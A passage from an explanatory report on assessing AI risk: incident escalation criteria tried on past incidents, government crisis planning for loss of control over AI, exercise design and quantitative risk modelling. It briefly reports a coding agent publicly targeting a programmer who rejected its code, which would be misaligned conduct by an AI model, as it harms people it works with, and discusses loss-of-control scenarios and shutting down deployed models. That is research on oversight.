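3. Did the AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
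4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did it cause permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is to escalate the incident, to alert other countries without a full joint response, or to discard it.

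| Past incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| People used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Russian military intelligence ran fake news campaigns | Escalate | Linked incidents with lasting effects across borders |
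| Russian-linked websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents with lasting effects across borders |
| A platform for AI agents exposed its database | Alert | Little known harm, but a serious near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation, but a sign of wider risk |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
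| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Existing rules exclude military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI wasn't part of the cause |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. The Grok images were harder to assess because each image might rate only level 2 or 3 on its own, even though users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Assessors escalated the case when they judged the images together. But when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical definitions, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. Both results therefore depended on the assessors' judgement of the total harm, and other assessors might have decided differently.

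The school shooting shows another limit. If a rule's first test is whether AI caused the harm, it will exclude a company's failure to pass on a warning, even though that failure may matter a great deal.

The exercise exposed more gaps in the EU and Californian reporting laws. Most duties under these laws begin only after harm has occurred. Under California's law, for example, stolen model weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. California also has a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is easy to apply but would not cover a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

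These rules work especially badly for ongoing harm. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If any such harm triggered a rule, the rule would apply all the time, but one that required a single event might never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises above an agreed level, as banks do with fraud losses, though developers would first have to agree on what to count.

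The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, all with hindsight. Because it chose notable incidents, the test can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce in ordinary use. A stronger test would include routine incidents and give independent assessors only the facts known on each date.

### Working out what a government needs to be able to do

Escalating an incident to a government achieves little if the government can't act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out what governments need without predicting which crisis will come.

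The planners consider four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three features, each with two possible values. A cyber scenario, for example, can be deliberate or accidental, involve a capability that few or many people have, and leave the key action to a human or an AI. The three features give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each. This makes it harder to fill the list with whatever currently worries them. In an earlier American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.

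The planners then list capabilities, each an action and its target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, they decide whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities. Governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions cover more of what biological attacks and cyberattacks require.

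Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Improving one capability would help little unless the others also worked.

Coordination ranked highly under most of the strategies the team considered, because it was useful in many scenarios and had few serious side effects. But mobilising institutions could decisively change the outcome in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI developers and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive, but they don't replace the ability to shut a model down.

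The numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They also assumed a generic competent government. A working drill could show whether a particular government can do what the plan requires.

### Making the results more reliable

People in an exercise know that nobody will lose money or get hurt, so they may choose drastic measures that they would hesitate to take in a real incident. They also expect something to go wrong, so they may react faster than usual. Unannounced tests reduce these problems. An organisation can send a realistic alert to the person on duty at a weekend, or phone the executive who must approve a shutdown and time how long they take to answer.

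As with seeded errors, staff should know that tests will happen but not when. A few people outside the response team need to know the date so they can stop the test if a real alert arrives or if someone is about to shut down a service that customers depend on.

An exercise tests only the dangers its designers thought of, so it helps to vary the scenarios. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Outsiders should write some of the scenarios, and a few should be false alarms, so that a team can't do well just by shutting everything down.

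Even a varied script may be too simple. Policymakers interviewed for *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) complained that tabletop exercises are poor at representing how people's actions affect one another. Having a live team play the attacker would help, because the team can respond to what the defenders do.

Few exercises have enough teams to support general conclusions. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to identify the attacker, but the share of similar groups that would want this could be as low as 47%, by the same calculation as for a clean record on seeded errors. If ten groups had all wanted this, the lower limit would be 74%.

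Repeating an exercise is most useful when organisers use the runs to compare different conditions. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. If they chose those groups at random and timed every group's decisions, they could measure how much it sped them up. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar comparison of three ways to analyse the same staged influence operation. Such studies need more groups than most organisers recruit. If decision times have a standard deviation of one hour, detecting an average difference of one hour with 80% power takes about 16 groups per condition.

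An exercise also achieves little if nobody fixes the faults it finds. Each fault needs a named owner and a deadline. Observers should later repeat the relevant part of the exercise with a different scenario, so that staff can't pass by remembering the answers. If an exercise finds 12 faults and managers report fixing 10, but only six of those fixes pass the new test, the organisation has fixed half of the faults.

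## Combining the evidence into one estimate of risk

Each method measures only part of a risk. The risk chain, H = A × s × (1 − d), combines the number of attempts (A), the chance that one succeeds if nobody intervenes (s) and the chance that someone stops it (d).

Take the manufacturer that receives fraudulent emails asking it to change suppliers' bank details, with invented monthly figures. Before attackers use AI, they make 200 attempts, 5% would succeed if nobody intervened, and people stop 60% of those. The manufacturer loses money 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4 times a month. A model test then suggests that AI-written emails would double the chance of success to 10%. At least three outcomes are consistent with that result:

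| | Attempts | Success if nobody intervenes | Stopped | Losses a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 5% | 60% | 4 |
| Nothing else changes | 200 | 10% | 60% | 8 |
| More attempts, weaker checking | 300 | 10% | 50% | 15 |
| Better checking | 200 | 10% | 80% | 4 |

Losses could double, nearly quadruple or stay the same, and the model test can't show which will happen.

The count of attempts in the formula has to allow for forgeries that nobody noticed. The 60% combines two pieces of evidence. If staff stop half the false requests in a seeded-error study, and the bank, according to its records, recovers the money in a fifth of the remaining cases, then d = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

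The manufacturer can also check the estimated total against its accounts, because unpaid suppliers complain. If the estimate is 8 losses a month, or 24 in three months, and the accounts show only 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and at least one of the terms in the estimate is probably wrong.

### Ranges and simulation

Nobody knows these terms exactly, so the analyst should replace each figure with a range. Suppose the evidence supports 200 to 300 attempts a month, a 7% to 13% chance of success, and a stopping rate of 40% to 90%. Multiplying the best values gives 1.4 losses a month, and the worst give 23.4. Both results are possible, but it would take a coincidence for every term to be at its extreme.

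A Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the values in between are. A computer picks a random value for each term from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the computer picks each one independently, the average is about 8.8 losses a month. 90% of results fall between about 3 and 16, and 87% are above the original figure of 4.

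To find out which unknown matters most, the analyst varies one term at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints:

| Unknown | Range | Losses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 to 300 | 7 to 10.5 |
| Success if nobody intervenes | 7% to 13% | 6.1 to 11.4 |
| Stopped | 90% to 40% | 2.5 to 15 |

The stopping rate matters most. A study that narrowed it to between 60% and 70% would shrink the nine-in-ten range to about 6 to 12 losses, whereas an exact count of attempts would leave it at about 3 to 16. Knowing the stopping rate could also settle the finance director's decision. Suppose she will pay for a team to phone suppliers if losses exceed 10 a month. If staff and the bank stop 80%, losses stay below 8 even with the most attempts and the highest chance of success. If they stop only 40%, losses average 15. The next study should therefore be another seeded-error experiment.

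In real analyses, sometimes no single study stands out as the most useful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* simulated nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven. Its four factors, including the damage per attack, contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so studying any one of them would have left most of it unresolved.

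The shape of a range can also distort the result. In the other two scenarios, AI seemed to make attackers less dangerous. This was partly because language models, which supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

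An analyst who must report one number has to choose where in the range to take it from. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this as a choice about caution. Taking the upper end deliberately overestimates the risk, while taking the lower end avoids unnecessary regulation but underestimates the risk. It is more honest to give the manufacturer both ends and let the director choose how cautious to be.

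### Why the terms move together

The simulation sampled each term independently, which assumes that the number of attempts has no effect on how well people check. Most current risk models make this assumption, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls it "rarely justified".

Overseers tire as the volume of work grows. If attempts rise to 300 a month and overseers still stop 60% of them, the manufacturer has 12 losses a month. If the extra work lowers the stopping rate to 50%, it has 15. If the stopping rate in the simulation falls steadily from 90% to 40% as attempts rise from 200 to 300, the nine-in-ten range widens from 3–16 losses to about 2.5–18. The effect would be larger if the number of attempts were more uncertain.

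Attackers also respond to defences. If the manufacturer starts phoning suppliers, some attackers will move on to easier victims and A will fall. Others may learn to defeat the phone call, perhaps by imitating a supplier's voice, and the stopping rate will fall back. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* leaves out defenders' reactions, partly because attackers are thought to adopt AI faster, so its figures describe a case in which attackers improve and defenders do not respond.

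A single failure can disable several safeguards. Suppose the clerk and the second reviewer each miss 10% of false requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false requests get past both. But suppose that in 5% of cases the attacker has already changed the supplier's phone number in the company's records, so anyone who calls to check reaches the attacker. Then at least 5% of false requests get past both people, and losses are at least five times as high as the 1% figure suggests. Testing the clerk and the reviewer separately wouldn't reveal this. The software server in OpenAI's July incident was a similar weak point.

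Modelling every such link quickly becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five terms have ten possible pairs and ten terms have 45, and each link needs its own estimate, which is itself uncertain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which uses phishing as its case study, proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect others. Such a network can represent the effect of workload on checking, but a standard one can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

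For a small study, it is usually enough to write a few scenarios whose values fit together, like the three outcomes above, and to ask what single event could defeat two safeguards at once.

### Judging adoption and impact without a formula

Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to put even a range on the number of attempts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, offer a framework for judging it in words. The analyst starts with a specific misuse and tests whether the model can do it. Four questions then help to predict whether attackers will adopt it:

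- Does it cut their costs?
- Does it let them attack many more victims at once?
- Can people with little skill use it?
- Does it help them evade existing defences?

Three more questions concern impact: how capable and harmful the likely users are, whether the attack is new, and whether it lets more people become attackers.

Their case study looked at attackers who ask a chatbot for help with small technical tasks. The researchers wrote 100 requests in neutral language, such as how to search a computer's files for passwords, and sent them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests, and their answers were correct 33% to 55% of the time. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%.

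Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, even though the chatbots' compliance rate was above 90%. The chatbots sped up known techniques a little, but they didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale, and the user still needed technical knowledge.

The framework also gives a reason for caution about the manufacturer's doubled success rate. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another group's count dropped suddenly that March, and the group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably wasn't what limited the attackers. If so, better emails might not increase A much.

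The framework has no rule for weighing the answers to its questions, so two analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risk is moderate or high. The questions are still useful, but the researchers' verdict is out of date. They warned that more automation would change it, and the answers about cost, scale and skill are different now that agents can carry out most of an attack.

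### Asking experts when data are missing

If no study provides a figure, analysts can ask experts for one, using a procedure designed to limit bias. The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling* followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, each expert privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that these four questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and privately gave a second set of estimates.

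Collecting expert estimates is demanding. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part, and one ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was only a third of that figure. Analysts should therefore read the experts' written reasons as well as their numbers.

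#### Scoring

Analysts can check how good an expert's estimates are by asking questions whose answers will soon be known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several established methods, including repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and weighting experts by their performance.

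Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks without a model and 40% to complete them with one. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without a model and 5.2% with one. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, but the result is a good reason to test experts before giving their estimates extra weight.

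#### Pooling

The method of combining estimates can greatly change the result. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is 3.4% because the 10% estimate accounts for nearly all of it. Neither method is always right, so a study should publish the individual estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* pools estimates by using all the values from one randomly chosen expert in each run of its simulation. This keeps together estimates that depend on the same view of the world.

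#### A study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

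On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 28%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

The interval shows how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The definition also affects the estimate, since a $100 billion loss is far easier to imagine than a million deaths.

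Readers also can't combine the 18 figures as if they were independent, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Eighteen independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the study had no question about that overall chance.

### Whether the numbers help

Supporters of quantified estimates say that giving numbers makes people state assumptions they could leave hidden in a verbal argument. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic into six quantities, including how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning the attack.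 His estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers supplied their own figures, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Readers who disagree with one of the quantities can change it in an online calculator and see how much the estimate changes.

Numerical estimates can also help us judge whether a study is worth running, because forecasters can say how much its results would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

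Critics reply that such figures make guesses look more precise than they are. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the practice "pseudo-quantification". The forecasts of outbreak risk partly support this criticism. Before the trial results came out, the median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

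*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts well. This works for monthly fraud losses or the results of a trial, but very slowly for rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 1%, the first gives a 99% chance of ten years without a disaster and the second gives 90%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

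The critics are right that nobody should treat 1.0% as a measurement, or set a legal limit that depends on whether the true figure is 0.9% or 1.1%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. But an estimate can be useful for comparing options even if the total is badly wrong. Raising the manufacturer's stopping rate from 60% to 80% halves its losses whatever the number of attempts, provided that attackers don't adapt. Jackson and colleagues suggest that when models give different figures for the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking is worth acting on.

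A qualitative argument is better than a numerical estimate when analysts can't agree on how the harm would happen, or when the estimated range is so wide that it supports every option and no affordable study would narrow it. It is also better when one finding is enough to decide what to do. If an AI developer has nobody on duty at weekends with the authority to stop a dangerous test, the company should fix that without waiting for a probability estimate. A good qualitative argument still states its assumptions and what evidence would overturn it.

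### When to renew the estimate

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop didn't agree on how often to update an estimate, but they generally thought that events should trigger updates, as well as a regular schedule. These events include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or evidence that an assumption has failed. To notice a failed assumption, analysts need a list of every assumption, with its source and how confident they are in it.

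The manufacturer should therefore count attempts and losses every month, because these figures are easy to collect. It should repeat the seeded-error study when staff or workloads change substantially, and re-estimate the chance of success when a much better model comes out. It also makes sense to set a maximum age for each estimate, such as six months, in case nobody notices such a change.

Analysts can update a risk estimate with less work if they ask experts in advance about several levels of AI capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* did this by tying its estimates to specific benchmark tasks, so when a new model solves a harder task, the analyst can look up the matching estimate. The method stops working once models can solve every task. In autumn 2025, the best score the paper used on Cybench, one of its two benchmarks, was already 55%.
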